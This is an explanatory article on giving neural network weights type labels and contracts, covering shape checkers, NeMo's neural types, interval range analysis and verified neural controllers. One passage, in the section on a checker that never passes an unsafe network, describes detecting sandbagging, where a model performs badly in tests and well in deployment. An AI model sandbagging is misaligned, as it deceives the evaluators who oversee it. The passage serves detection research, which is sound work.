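# Type labels for neural network weights, and why trained weights resist reuse as modules

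## Weights, modules and types

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and, over many examples, adjusts every weight in small steps to reduce the error in the output. Programmers write ordinary software as named functions and, in many languages, give each function a type, a label for what it accepts and returns. A type checker compares these labels and rejects any program in which they conflict.

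If trained weights could carry type labels, engineers might treat a piece of a network as a module, meaning a part with a stated function that they can use, replace or check without examining the rest of the system. But a neuron or a group of weights usually stops working when someone moves it to another network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, observe that engineers can analyse, modify and reuse the components of conventional software independently, but typically treat a network as a monolithic function. Networks have visible subdivisions, but it remains unclear whether these mark units with a meaning of their own.

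### Layers

A neural network is built from layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) x and computes relu(Wx + b). The weight matrix W has one weight for each pair of input and output. The vector b has one bias for each output, which shifts that output's weighted sum up or down. The function relu (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each output of a layer is called a unit, or neuron.

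The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a network as a composition of layers, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Two layers with no nonlinear step between them would collapse into one, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. A relu between the layers prevents this. Each unit is then either on or off for a given input, and the network as a whole is piecewise linear.

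The chapter has a worked example small enough to follow by hand. There are three inputs, x, y and z, each 0 or 1. The output should equal y when x is 1, and z when x is 0. A person can set the weights directly:

```
h1 = relu(x + y − 1)
h2 = relu(−x + z)
output = sigmoid(−5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2)
```

The sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden unit h1 equals 1 when x and y are both 1, and is 0 otherwise. The hidden unit h2 equals 1 when x is 0 and z is 1, and is 0 otherwise. The output comes within about 0.7% of the right answer. Training a network of the same shape on the same task produced this instead:

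```
h1 = relu(2.47·x + 0.0000236·y − 2.74·z + 2.74)
h2 = relu(3.62·x + 4.01·y + 0.228·z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)
```

This network is also accurate, to 1% in the worst case, but its hidden units play different roles. The 4.95 makes the output "yes" by default. The learned h1, which is positive unless x is 0 and z is 1, changes the output to "no", and the learned h2 restores the "yes" when x and y are both 1. Another training run could give quite different weights again. According to the chapter, weights as easy to explain as the hand-set ones do not arise in practice. Networks also soon become too large to interpret this way. The chapter's next example, a recogniser of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, already has 407,050 weights and biases.

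### The transformer

Language models such as GPT-2 use a layer arrangement called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes the rest of the network as components that read from it and add to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, and a final matrix turns the stream into a prediction of the next token. Each attention layer has several heads, which independently move information from one token's stream to another's, and their outputs add. An MLP block works on one token at a time, passing the vector through a relu-style layer and a second matrix, then adding the result back. The stream does no computation itself. It is the sum of the original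 token's vector and everything the layers have added since, and information stays in it until a later layer cancels it. Its individual coordinates have no special status, since one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream is also crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This is one source of the overlapping storage that researchers call superposition.

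### What a type checker does

Suppose a function f has type A → B, meaning that it takes an A and returns a B, and a function g has type B → C. To decide whether g can follow f, the checker compares what f returns with what g accepts. Both are B, so the combination has type A → C. The checker can then match that combination with something that accepts a C, and so on up to the whole program. It doesn't need to reexamine the code of f or g, because it has already checked each function once against its type, confirming for example that f returns a B whenever it receives an A.

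In 2002, Benjamin Pierce defined a type system as "a tractable syntactic method for proving the absence of certain program behaviors", a definition reproduced in the online textbook OpenDSA. "Syntactic" means that the checker works from the text of the program without running it, and "tractable" means that it finishes in a reasonable time. "Proving" is the most important word for neural networks, because a proof covers all inputs and not just those that somebody tested.

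A checker is sound if it never accepts a system that breaks the stated property, though it may reject some systems that satisfy it. For example, a program might produce the number 3 if 2 + 2 = 4 and the word "three" otherwise, then add 1 to the result. This program never goes wrong, but many type checkers reject it because they compare the labels of the two branches without working out which branch will run. In *AI Safety via Static Analysis*, the programmer gelisam (2026) argues that such rejections are acceptable for neural networks, because passing an unsafe network could lead to irreparable damage, while rejecting a safe one only means some further training. That seems right, but soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects everything is also sound. gelisam also reports that retraining until the checker accepts did not work without a change to the training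 algorithm.

A check is compositional when it uses only the labels of the parts and the way they connect. A chain of twenty functions, each with ten possible paths through its code, has up to 10²⁰ paths in total. Checking it by parts requires examining only 200 paths and comparing 19 pairs of labels. If a programmer rewrites one function but keeps its label, only ten paths need checking again. The number of cases can be even larger in a neural network: the 512 hidden units of the digit recogniser allow up to 2⁵¹² patterns of on and off. Lee and colleagues found that where they could split a classifier into smaller components that preserved its decisions, verifying the components was more efficient than verifying the original.

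How much work is saved by checking parts separately depends on how much detail the labels leave out. If g works only on even numbers and f returns only even numbers, but f's output is labeled "whole number", a sound checker has to reject a combination that would have worked. Refining the label to "even whole number" fixes this. But when g depends on a great many details of f, a label that captures them all becomes as complicated as f itself, and checking the parts separately saves no work.

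### Three questions

The question of whether weights can have types runs together three others:

- Can a set of weights carry a label that holds in every context?
- Can a machine check such labels part by part?
- Can someone reuse the labelled part elsewhere and have it work?

For an ordinary software function, a yes to one usually comes with a yes to the others. Take a function that converts temperatures by computing 1.8c + 32, with the type Celsius → Fahrenheit. Its code mentions nothing except its argument c, so the label holds in whatever program the function sits. By comparing labels alone, a checker can connect it to a frost alarm that accepts Fahrenheit, and can reject an attempt to feed it kelvins. Anyone can paste it into another program and get the same answers. All of this rests on one fact: the function touches the rest of the program only through its argument and its result,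 and the programmers have agreed what those two numbers stand for. (Software can lose this property as well, for instance when a function depends on a global variable that other code changes.)

The Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula is also a one-unit linear layer, with weight 1.8 and bias 32. Inside a network, no declaration fixes what the layer's input represents. That depends on the weights upstream, and the use of the result depends on the weights downstream. So the label "returns 1.8 times its input plus 32" is true of the layer in any network, but "converts Celsius to Fahrenheit" is true only if the surrounding weights supply a Celsius temperature and use the result as Fahrenheit.

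In networks, then, the three answers can differ. The two small networks above show that a label can hold without reuse following from it. The hand-set h1 and the learned h2 do the same job: each is large when x and y are both 1, and zero or fairly close to it otherwise. When the learned h2 replaces h1 in the hand-set network, the output is still right in all eight cases, with a worst error of about 4%. But when the hand-set h1 replaces h2 in the learned network, the output for x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 falls to almost 0, when it should be 1. Overriding the veto in that case takes a value of at least about 2.7, and the hand-set unit supplies only 1. Multiplying its output by 4 fixes every case, but the label "large when x and y are both 1" doesn't include the size required. A label that did would have revealed the mismatch, but it would have described the requirements of one particular network.

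A type check can also pass when the labels are too weak to matter. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates (Kozyra and Bronstein, *Interfaces and Modules*, 2026), and each of the model's twelve blocks takes in and returns vectors of that length. A checker that compared only sizes would therefore accept the blocks in any of 479,001,600 orders, although training fitted them to work in one.

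A network can have a strong type label as a whole even if its parts have none. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, proved that a simulated car with a neural controller never leaves the road in a crosswind, given limits on how fast the wind shifts and how far the sensor errs. One part of the proof shows that the car stays on the road with any controller that satisfies a certain inequality, and the other shows that this particular network satisfies it. An engineer who swapped in a different network would need to redo only the second part. The entire network is therefore a module in the full sense, but Daggitt and colleagues write that what lies inside it "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition".

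### The main views

Researchers have taken roughly five positions on where labels could go. Kozyra and Bronstein want to build encoders that take trained networks as input. They attach types to a network's operations and to the coordinate spaces between them, so that a compiler can work out which axes of which weight matrices must change together. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, treat a property such as robustness (small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output) as a type refined by a condition. Such a type is similar to a contract, a label of the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for functional parts in the trained weights and do not expect those parts to correspond to neurons, attention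 heads or layers. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, argue that ordinary training does not by itself keep functions separate, so they can end up depending on overlapping weights (weight entanglement). They also argue that designers have to build separable parts into the training. The sceptical position, which Daggitt and colleagues state in passing, is that a network's internal representations have no interpretable symbolic meaning. On this view, the whole network is the smallest thing worth labelling.

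## Type labels on the data passed between components

One way to add types to neural networks is to label the vectors passed between components instead of the weights. Chris Olah, a researcher known for interpreting neural networks, described the underlying analogy in his 2015 essay *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*.

A computer stores everything as bits, and a type determines how to read them. The same 32 bits represent one number if they encode an integer and another if they encode a decimal fraction. The layers of a network store everything as vectors, which training arranges in a particular way. It might place photographs of similar faces close together, for example. Olah calls such an arrangement a representation and compares it to a type. Just as two functions compose only if their types match, two layers compose only if the first produces the representation that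 the second was trained to receive. A vector in any other representation is useless to the second layer, even if it has the right length.

In a plain chain of layers this requirement is easy to overlook, because training fits each layer to its neighbours anyway. It matters more where several paths meet. Olah imagines a network that accepts both colour and greyscale photographs of people and predicts both age and gender. Two input parts map the two kinds of photograph into one shared representation, R, and two output parts start from R:

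```
colour    → R        R → age
greyscale → R        R → gender
```

Either part on the left fits either part on the right. Ten kinds of input and ten tasks would need twenty parts, rather than a hundred separate networks. The output parts also learn from both kinds of photograph. In a more striking case that Olah mentions, researchers mapped words from two languages into one representation and found translations they had not supplied.

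A recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, fits the analogy even better. At every step it uses the same weights to combine a running summary with the next word, so each step has the type (R, word) → R. The output summary must be in the same representation as the input summary because the next step takes it as input. Functional programmers call this pattern a fold.

This is real reuse, since one set of weights works in many places. But the parts were trained together, and that training determined what R is. A type checker would need a definition of R, and nobody wrote one down. Existing tools check simpler things.

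### Shapes

Networks handle data as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more axes. A tensor's shape is the list of its axis lengths. In many languages a tensor's type doesn't include its shape, but a dependent type can, because it may contain a value such as the number 3. A layer with three inputs and five outputs then has the type Vector 3 → Vector 5. Its weight matrix has three weights in each row, so a fourth input would have no weight to multiply. If a programmer connects a 4-vector to this layer, the type checker compares 4 with 3 and rejects the program before it runs. Justin Le's *Practical Dependent Types in Haskell* is a tutorial on building networks in this style. Bruno Gavranović's *TensorType* (2026) extends the idea from rectangular arrays to trees, so that asking for a branch a tree lacks is also a compile-time error.

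Without such a check, the 4-vector would cause a crash at the multiplication, possibly after a long wait for the data to load. Other mistakes cause no crash. If a programmer subtracts a list of 100 numbers from a column of 100 numbers, PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, pairs every entry in the column with every entry in the list and returns a 100 × 100 table, and the program continues with the wrong result.

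Sizes are often calculated, which makes them harder to check. Sliding a window 7 pixels high down an image 5 pixels high gives 5 − 7 + 1 = −1 rows of output, which is impossible. *Refty* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) attaches formulas for such conditions to each operation, covering both the tensors and settings such as the window size. The tool collects the formulas for a whole model and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy them all. It can therefore check a range of settings before an expensive training run.

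The talk *Tensor Shapes in the Type System* (2026) describes an experimental feature of Pyrefly, a type checker for Python, in which an axis length can be a number, a symbol or an expression such as 4·n. For example, the rule for matrix multiplication is that an n × k matrix times a k × m matrix gives an n × m matrix, whatever the three numbers are. Pyrefly decides whether two expressions are equal by simplifying both and comparing the results symbol by symbol, without a solver. For operations with complicated effects on shape, it uses short programs that compute the output's shape without using the data. Programmers annotate the inputs and outputs of their functions, and Pyrefly works out the shapes inside, so the check is compositional.

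It replaces the habit of writing shapes in comments. The talk's main example is nanoGPT, a small teaching version of GPT-2 in which Andrej Karpathy noted the shapes by hand throughout the code. Pyrefly can infer them and show them in the editor. The developers have also converted a range of other open-source models, mostly with AI agents, and report that the checker needs few exceptions. Pyrefly still cannot verify some true equations. If a model splits a vector of length n into h equal pieces, rounding down, and then rejoins them, the result has length n only when h divides n. With n = 768 and h = 10, for example, each piece has length 76 and the result has length 760. Pyrefly doesn't yet let a programmer declare that h divides n, so it cannot use that fact.

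A programmer can also write Any for an unknown size, which switches off the check there. That makes it easier to add shapes to existing code gradually, but a program can then pass the checker with a mistake where Any is used. Pyrefly's documentation now covers NumPy and JAX as well as PyTorch. It gives an example similar to the 4-vector one, in which the data has three features per row and the checker rejects a coefficient matrix that doesn't have three rows.

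### What the axes and numbers stand for

Two tensors can have the same shape even though their axes mean different things. Suppose one programmer writes an encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and another writes a decoder, which turns those vectors into text. The components process a batch of 32 recordings, each with 100 time steps and 256 numbers (channels) per step. The decoder expects the axes in the order batch, time, channel, but the encoder puts time first and returns a 100 × 32 × 256 tensor. Since batches and recordings vary in size, the decoder accepts any lengths for the first two axes. It therefore processes 100 "recordings" of 32 steps, each combining one time step from each of the 32 real recordings. A shape checker reports no error unless a later step requires the batch size to match the number of transcripts.

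In *NeMo*, Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues (2019) use this swap to motivate what they call neural types. They write that ordinary frameworks run the faulty model without raising an error, but training fails to converge and the developer has to hunt for the cause. NeMo, their toolkit at the chip company NVIDIA, gives each axis a label such as Batch, Time or Channel, with an optional length. When the programmer connects the encoder to the decoder, NeMo compares the two lists of labels and reports that swapping two axes would make them match.

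The labels form a hierarchy. A module that accepts any embedding (a vector standing for some item) also accepts a word embedding, but a module built for word embeddings doesn't accept every embedding. The labelled parts are large components such as encoders, decoders, language models and loss functions. Kuchaiev and colleagues advise that a module's inputs and outputs should "make sense" to expose, which usually rules out a single layer.

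NVIDIA still maintains neural types, though it says the original NeMo repository now concentrates on speech and other functions have moved to separate libraries. The 2019 version labeled the meaning of a tensor's axes, and NVIDIA's *Neural Types* documentation describes an additional label for the numbers inside the tensor. For example, audio sampled 8,000 times a second is incompatible with audio sampled 16,000 times a second, although both are lists of numbers. The documentation also distinguishes two kinds of spectrogram (a record of how strong each frequency is over time), mel and MFCC. A module that takes spectrograms in general accepts both, but a module that takes one kind does not accept the other.

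NeMo enforces type labels less strictly than a typical typed language does. It originally compared labels while the programmer was laying out the model, before any data flowed. It now compares them when the program passes one module's output to the next. According to NVIDIA's *Neural Modules*, a tensor without a label passes unchecked, and programmers can turn off checking for a block of code.

The case for these labels is strongest where people have defined the data's meaning outside the network. For example, a sampling rate describes a recording, a mel spectrogram is computed with a published formula, and a token number refers to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Two speech recognisers that turn 16 kHz audio into English text can replace each other even if their weights have nothing in common, because training did not determine what the audio or the text means. At these boundaries, a type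 label works roughly as it does for ordinary functions, and it catches mistakes that would otherwise take days to find.

### Networks that can only produce well-typed output

Types can also constrain a network's final output. Language models increasingly write programs in Idris, Lean and Agda, whose types can express detailed properties of a result. Yet most leading models learn to produce a single type of output, a list of tokens, and type checking happens separately, as Gavranović observes in the post *Types and Neural Networks* (April 2026). Gavranović proposes making the type system part of training.

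TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises the post's criticism of two existing methods. Suppose the required type is Either Char Double, a value that is either a character or a decimal number, and the model begins its answer with "[1, 2". No value of this type starts with a square bracket, so the answer can no longer be valid. The first method compiles the answer only after generating all of it, so the model finishes the answer before the error is detected. The second method, constrained decoding, uses a type checker before each token to block any token that would break the type. The output always passes the type check, but the weights don't change. If the model gives 95% of its probability to blocked tokens, the system has to choose among the remaining 5%, and the result may have the right type but make no sense.

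In Gavranović's alternative, the network has separate learned functions for the choice and for each possible result. With x as the input and p as the weights, they are:

```
choice(x, p)  → a probability for each of the two types
first(x, p)   → a value of type A
second(x, p)  → a value of type B
```

The program draws one of the two types at random according to these probabilities and returns the matching value. An ordinary if-statement would also guarantee a well-typed result, but training could not easily correct a wrong choice. Changing the weights slightly usually leads to the same branch, so the error doesn't show which way to adjust them. Probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so training can gradually shift them towards the better branch.

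Gavranović writes that the work began with the question of how to train a network to generate a dependent pair "correct-by-construction". In a dependent pair, the value of the first item determines the type of the second, as with a number n and a vector of length n. The network would choose n and then use a function that returns only vectors of that length, so it could never pair the number 3 with a vector of length 4. Generating an entire program is much harder because each choice affects which types are allowed later. Gavranović had not released an implementation when the post appeared.

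The post supports the proposal with a comparison from chess. GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion weights, reaches a rating of about 1371 and makes an illegal move in 30% of its games. AlphaZero, which has the rules built into its training, exceeds 3400 with fewer than 60 million weights and never makes an illegal move. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of practice and search. AlphaZero trained only on board games, playing against itself an enormous number of times, and it searches through future moves before choosing one.

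Even if the method works as well as Gavranović hopes, it would give a type to the output and not to the weights. The function called "first" above returns an A for every possible p, including the random numbers that training starts from. That guarantee comes from how a programmer assembled the network, and training determines whether the A is a good one. For example, a network that should produce a function that adds 1 to an integer could instead produce one that subtracts 1, since both have the type Integer → Integer. More detailed types would rule out more wrong answers, but they would still describe the program the network produces. To label the weights themselves, a type would have to distinguish the values of p that do a certain job from the values that don't.

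### Labels that nobody checks against the vectors

The other labels in this section don't capture that distinction either. If someone replaced every weight in a trained speech recogniser with a random number, Refty, Pyrefly and NeMo would still accept the model.

NeMo compares type labels without reading the numbers in the tensor. The comparison function, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo.core.neural_types.elements* (2020), checks whether two labels belong to the same class or whether one is a special case of the other. If the classes match, it also compares any declared details, such as the sampling rate. The file gives raw audio the same one-sentence description as the output of an acoustic encoder, presumably a copying slip, but this doesn't affect the checks because the descriptions are for human readers.

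When a programmer labels a tensor "log probabilities", the label is a claim about what the tensor contains. A checker could at least test that claim on particular data, because the probabilities should add up to 1, but a learned representation has no agreed definition to test against. NeMo uses one label, AcousticEncodedRepresentation, for the output of acoustic encoders in general. The outputs of two separately trained encoders would both carry this label, so the checker would let a decoder trained with the first encoder accept vectors from the second, even though networks of identical shape can have incompatible hidden units.

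NeMo's demonstration of reuse avoids this problem by training after the parts are connected. Kuchaiev and colleagues take the encoder design from Jasper, a speech recogniser, and attach a different decoder through a connector that corrects a mismatch in dimensions. The program then computes a training loss for the combination. The labels help the programmer assemble parts that can be trained together, but training still has to produce the shared representation, much as in Olah's example.

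NeMo lets programmers define their own labels, so a team could make the checks stricter by creating a new label for each training run. The checker would then refuse to connect an encoder and a decoder from different runs. This would prevent the bad connection, but it would also reject every replacement encoder, including any that happened to work. The team would also have to remember to create a new label after further training, which could change the representation. The label would identify the run a vector came from but not what the vector represents. Tools such as Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do, use a different kind of label that a prover can test against the actual weights.

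## Labels that state proven behaviour

A label can also state what a component does, in a form that a machine can prove from the component's weights. Such labels are usually contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's inputs and G is a guarantee about its outputs whenever A holds. If the inputs violate A, the contract allows any output.

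The two small networks described earlier, which should return y when x is 1 and z when x is 0, both satisfy this contract:

```
A: x = 1, y = 0, and z is anywhere from 0 to 1
G: the output is below 0.01
```

The contract fits both networks, although their hidden units play different roles, because it mentions only inputs and outputs.

### Joining and replacing parts

Suppose one part has the contract (A₁, G₁) and passes its outputs to a second part with the contract (A₂, G₂). If G₁ implies A₂, the two parts in sequence satisfy (A₁, G₂). This is the same step as matching a function that returns a B with one that accepts a B, except that the labels don't have to be equal. For example, a part that guarantees a number between 2 and 3 can pass its output to a part that assumes a number between 0 and 10.

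Under this rule, the failed swap between the two small networks can be explained by comparing a guarantee with an assumption. The hand-set unit has the guarantee "returns 1 when x and y are both 1", which is true in any network. The learned output layer has the assumption "needs at least about 2.7 in this case". Since 1 is less than 2.7, a checker can reject the swap without running the network, and the unit's label doesn't have to describe every network that might receive it.

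Contracts also give a test for replacement, called refinement. A new part can replace an old one if it assumes no more and, wherever the old assumption holds, guarantees no less. For example, a controller that accepts sensor readings up to 5 and errs by at most 1 can replace a controller that accepts readings up to 3.25 and errs by at most 1.25. The reverse replacement would be unsafe.

Researchers have applied these ideas to neural networks for some years. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts for autonomous systems that contain neural networks, so that engineers could verify such systems in pieces. Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, built two libraries in which a programmer adds a condition to a network's type and a solver checks it. The condition might be that the network is robust, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as follows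 for a network f and a particular input a:

```
for every x:  if |x − a| ≤ ε  then  |f(x) − f(a)| ≤ δ
```

Here ε and δ are small numbers and the bars measure distance. The condition must hold for every x, including inputs that appear in no dataset, so neither good training data nor a long series of tests can establish it.

### Computing the range of an output

Range analysis is a cheap way to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Instead of one number for each input, it starts with an interval that contains every value the input could take, and it computes an interval for each unit, layer by layer. Take a unit with weights wᵢ and bias b, whose inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Before the relu, its value lies between these two numbers:

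```
lowest  = b + sum of (wᵢ·lᵢ if wᵢ is positive, wᵢ·uᵢ if negative)
highest = b + sum of (wᵢ·uᵢ if wᵢ is positive, wᵢ·lᵢ if negative)
```

A negative weight swaps the ends of the input's interval because a larger input then makes the sum smaller. The relu's output never decreases as its input increases, so the unit's output lies between max(0, lowest) and max(0, highest). These intervals become the inputs of the next layer.

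Each weight takes part in two multiplications, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. The digit recogniser with 512 hidden units needs about 813,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. The laptop would never finish going through all 2⁵¹² possible patterns of on and off units.

The method proves the contract above for both small networks. In the hand-set one, with x = 1 and y = 0, the first hidden unit is relu(0) = 0. The second is relu(z − 1), which is also 0 because z − 1 lies between −1 and 0. The output is therefore sigmoid(−5), or about 0.007. In the learned network, the first hidden unit lies between 2.47 and 5.21 and the second between 0 and 0.008. The sigmoid's input is at most −5.91, so the output is at most about 0.003. Both proofs cover z = 0.5, although the task uses only 0 and 1.

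Range analysis can also fail on something obvious. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let two hidden units compute the same thing:

```
h1 = relu(x)
h2 = relu(x)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The true output is always 0. Range analysis finds that h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1]. The difference between two such numbers can range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, so the analysis gives [−1, 1] as the range of y. The interval labels on h1 and h2 are correct and as tight as they can be, but they omit the fact that h1 and h2 rise and fall together.

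Adding the relation h1 = h2 to the label recovers the lost information, because y is then h1 − h1 = 0. In contract terms, the first layer guarantees h1 = h2, and the output unit needs exactly that assumption to guarantee y = 0. A label for a group of units therefore has to record how the units relate as well as what each can do alone.

Writing each unit as a formula in x can replace such relations when x lies between 0 and 1, where relu(x) is just x. If x ranges from −1 to 1, relu(x) bends at 0, and a common technique is to enclose the bend between straight lines. At x = 0, these lines allow each unit any value from 0 to ½, so h1 − h2 could be anything from −½ to ½, whereas the relation h1 = h2 still gives exactly 0.

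The hand-set network shows the same effect with a less artificial relation. If x, y and z each range from 0 to 1, both hidden units lie in [0, 1], and range analysis gives an upper bound of 15 for the sum −5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2. The true maximum is 5, because h1 can't exceed x and h2 can't exceed 1 − x, so h1 + h2 is never more than 1. This inequality reflects the network's purpose, which is to use x to select either y or z.

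A person can spot this in a network with two hidden units, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs of units, and a useful relation may involve more than two units or hold only approximately. So the choice of relations largely determines whether a contract is short enough to be worth having.

### A checker that never passes an unsafe network

gelisam built two interactive demonstrations of range analysis in 2026. In the first, called parity-bot, a page displays a small network's inputs as a grid and marks the wrong answers in red. After training, the network is right on almost every input, but a few mistakes remain, in different places each time. The safety property is that no mistake falls in the top row. gelisam admits that this is contrived, but it illustrates the weakness of testing well, since somebody who tried a handful of inputs would probably see no mistakes at all.

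The checker computes a range of outputs for a range of inputs, in time linear in the number of weights. Searching for individual mistakes would take exponential time. The check is sound because the computed range contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If every value in the range is acceptable, no input in the top row can give a wrong answer. The range may also contain values the network never produces, which can cause needless rejections.

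Part of this excess comes from lost relations, as with h1 and h2, and part comes from the shape of the input range. In gelisam's example, the network must still give "fish" a probability above 50% after a photograph of a fish is changed by less than some distance r. The photographs within that distance form a ball around the original. Separate ranges for each pixel form a cube around that ball, and the corners of the cube contain photographs that the requirement doesn't cover. The ball fills 79% of the cube with two pixels (a disc in a square), but only about 0.25% with ten.

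The second demonstration concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs badly in tests and well after deployment. Each row of the grid is now a context, either a test or a deployment, and each column is a set of numbers to add. A sandbagging model that adds perfectly in some deployment has at least one row without mistakes, so gelisam counts a model as honest if every row contains a mistake. The checker proves that the model gets some entire column wrong, which is a stronger condition because it guarantees a mistake in every row. It therefore rejects honest models that get no column entirely wrong.

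At a hackathon in January 2026, 24 of the 65 submitted projects tried to measure whether a model was deceptive. By gelisam's account, this was the only one guaranteed never to label an unsafe model safe. But the guarantee depends on the definition used, and a proof about the weights can't correct a poorly chosen one. A model would pass if it got one sum wrong everywhere, failed half of the others in tests and answered all of the others correctly in deployment, though most people would call that sandbagging. The method also needs further work before it could apply to language models, because attention layers make the computed ranges too wide to be useful.

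### A car that stays on the road

The car in a crosswind, mentioned earlier as a case where a whole network is a module, shows how a contract connects a network to the rest of a system. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, adapted it from an older verification problem by Boyer, Green and Moore, and gave the car a neural controller to demonstrate the Vehicle language. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it when its position lies between −3 and 3. At each step the system changes as follows:

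```
wind     = wind + shift            (shift is at most 1 either way)
position = position + velocity + wind
reading  = position + error        (error is at most 0.25 either way)
velocity = velocity + controller(reading, previous reading)
```

The controller is a neural network. If x is the latest sensor reading and y the previous one, its contract is:

```
if    |x| ≤ 3.25  and  |y| ≤ 3.25
then  |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
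```

In other words, the network has to return y − 2x, give or take 1.25. To see why, suppose first that the sensor is perfect and the wind is constant. Without steering, the car would repeat its last move, so its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. Adding the previous position and subtracting twice the current one cancels this exactly, so the car lands on the centre line.

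Real conditions add four disturbances. The wind can shift by 1. The error in the latest reading counts twice, for up to 0.5, and the error in the previous reading adds up to 0.25. The network itself can be off by less than 1.25. These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is at most 3.25, which satisfies the contract's assumption, so the argument applies again at each step and covers a journey of any length, even though the model has no limit on the wind speed or the car's sideways velocity.

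Different programs handle the two halves of the proof. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, searches for two readings within the permitted range for which the network breaks the inequality. It is sound and complete, so a failed search proves that no such readings exist. Agda, a theorem prover, then takes the inequality as given and checks every step of the mathematical argument about the road.

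The network has more than 20,000 units in three layers. Earlier work that represented networks inside a theorem prover managed only 10 or 20 units. Daggitt and colleagues avoid that limit by leaving the network in its ordinary file and giving Agda only the contract. They concede that the network is far larger than the task requires. A single linear unit with weights −2 and 1 would satisfy the contract, so the example demonstrates the method of proof rather than control of a difficult system.

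Vehicle also stores a hash of the network's file, a short code that changes if the file changes. When the theorem prover rechecks the proof, Vehicle compares the stored hash with the current file's hash. If somebody has retrained the network, Vehicle no longer accepts the old result, a protection that NeMo's labels lack.

Interval labels could not have expressed this contract. Over the permitted readings, a perfect controller returns anything from −9.75 to 9.75. Combining that range with the separate ranges of 2x and y shows only that the quantity in the contract lies between −19.5 and 19.5, but the proof needs a bound of 1.25. As with h1 − h2, the intervals omit a relation, this time between the output and the inputs. Dividing the readings into squares of side 0.1 would reduce the uncertainty for a perfect controller to 0.3, but would require 4,225 separate checks. The number of pieces multiplies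 with every extra input, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### The same contract in other theorem provers

In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle from Agda to three other theorem provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car's safety in all four. Each connection took less than a thousand lines of code inside Vehicle. Because the two halves of the proof are separate, researchers can switch provers without changing how they verify the network. Those who need calculus, for example, can now move from Agda, whose standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, to a prover that supports it.

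They used Rocq for a harder case, a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They aimed to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

The concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the device never gives a dose before the previous one has peaked. The drug already in the body can then only decline, so the highest possible total is the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose. The network's contract requires this total to stay within the limit. Marabou proved that a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units meets the contract, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that meeting the contract keeps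 the patient safe.

The peak occurs at a time given by a logarithm, which may be irrational, and Marabou cannot represent irrational numbers. Vehicle therefore gives Marabou slightly pessimistic fractions, and Rocq, which shares only the contract with the other tools, proves that these fractions bound the true values.

The simplified patient model treats the body as one well-mixed volume of blood, and the design called for training on simulated data. The proof also has two gaps. The theorem provers rely on Vehicle and Marabou for the network's contract without checking it themselves, so an error in either tool would undermine the result. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that verifiers often use exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

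### Keeping the meaning of the numbers

A contract about sensor readings is not yet a contract about a network's inputs. Engineers usually rescale data before a network receives it, and in a 2025 version of the car example the permitted readings, from −3.25 to 3.25, became inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. This corresponds to adding 4 and dividing by 8. The inequality that Marabou has to prove changes to match:

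```
2.75 < 16·(latest input) − 8·(previous input) + output < 5.25
```

The rescaled contract places the same requirement on the car as the original, but nobody could tell that by reading it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in the talk *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, call the distance between the two forms the embedding gap. A full proof has to cover the environment, the network and the translation between the two forms. They propose that engineers write the contract in terms of positions and velocities, and that Vehicle derive the rescaled version automatically.

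Suppose a programmer later changed the rescaling to adding 5 and dividing by 10. The inputs would run from 0.175 to 0.825, which is still within the permitted range. Marabou's proof about the network would still be valid, as would Agda's argument about the road for a controller that met the contract. But the network would now respond as if the car were somewhere else, and the car could leave the road.

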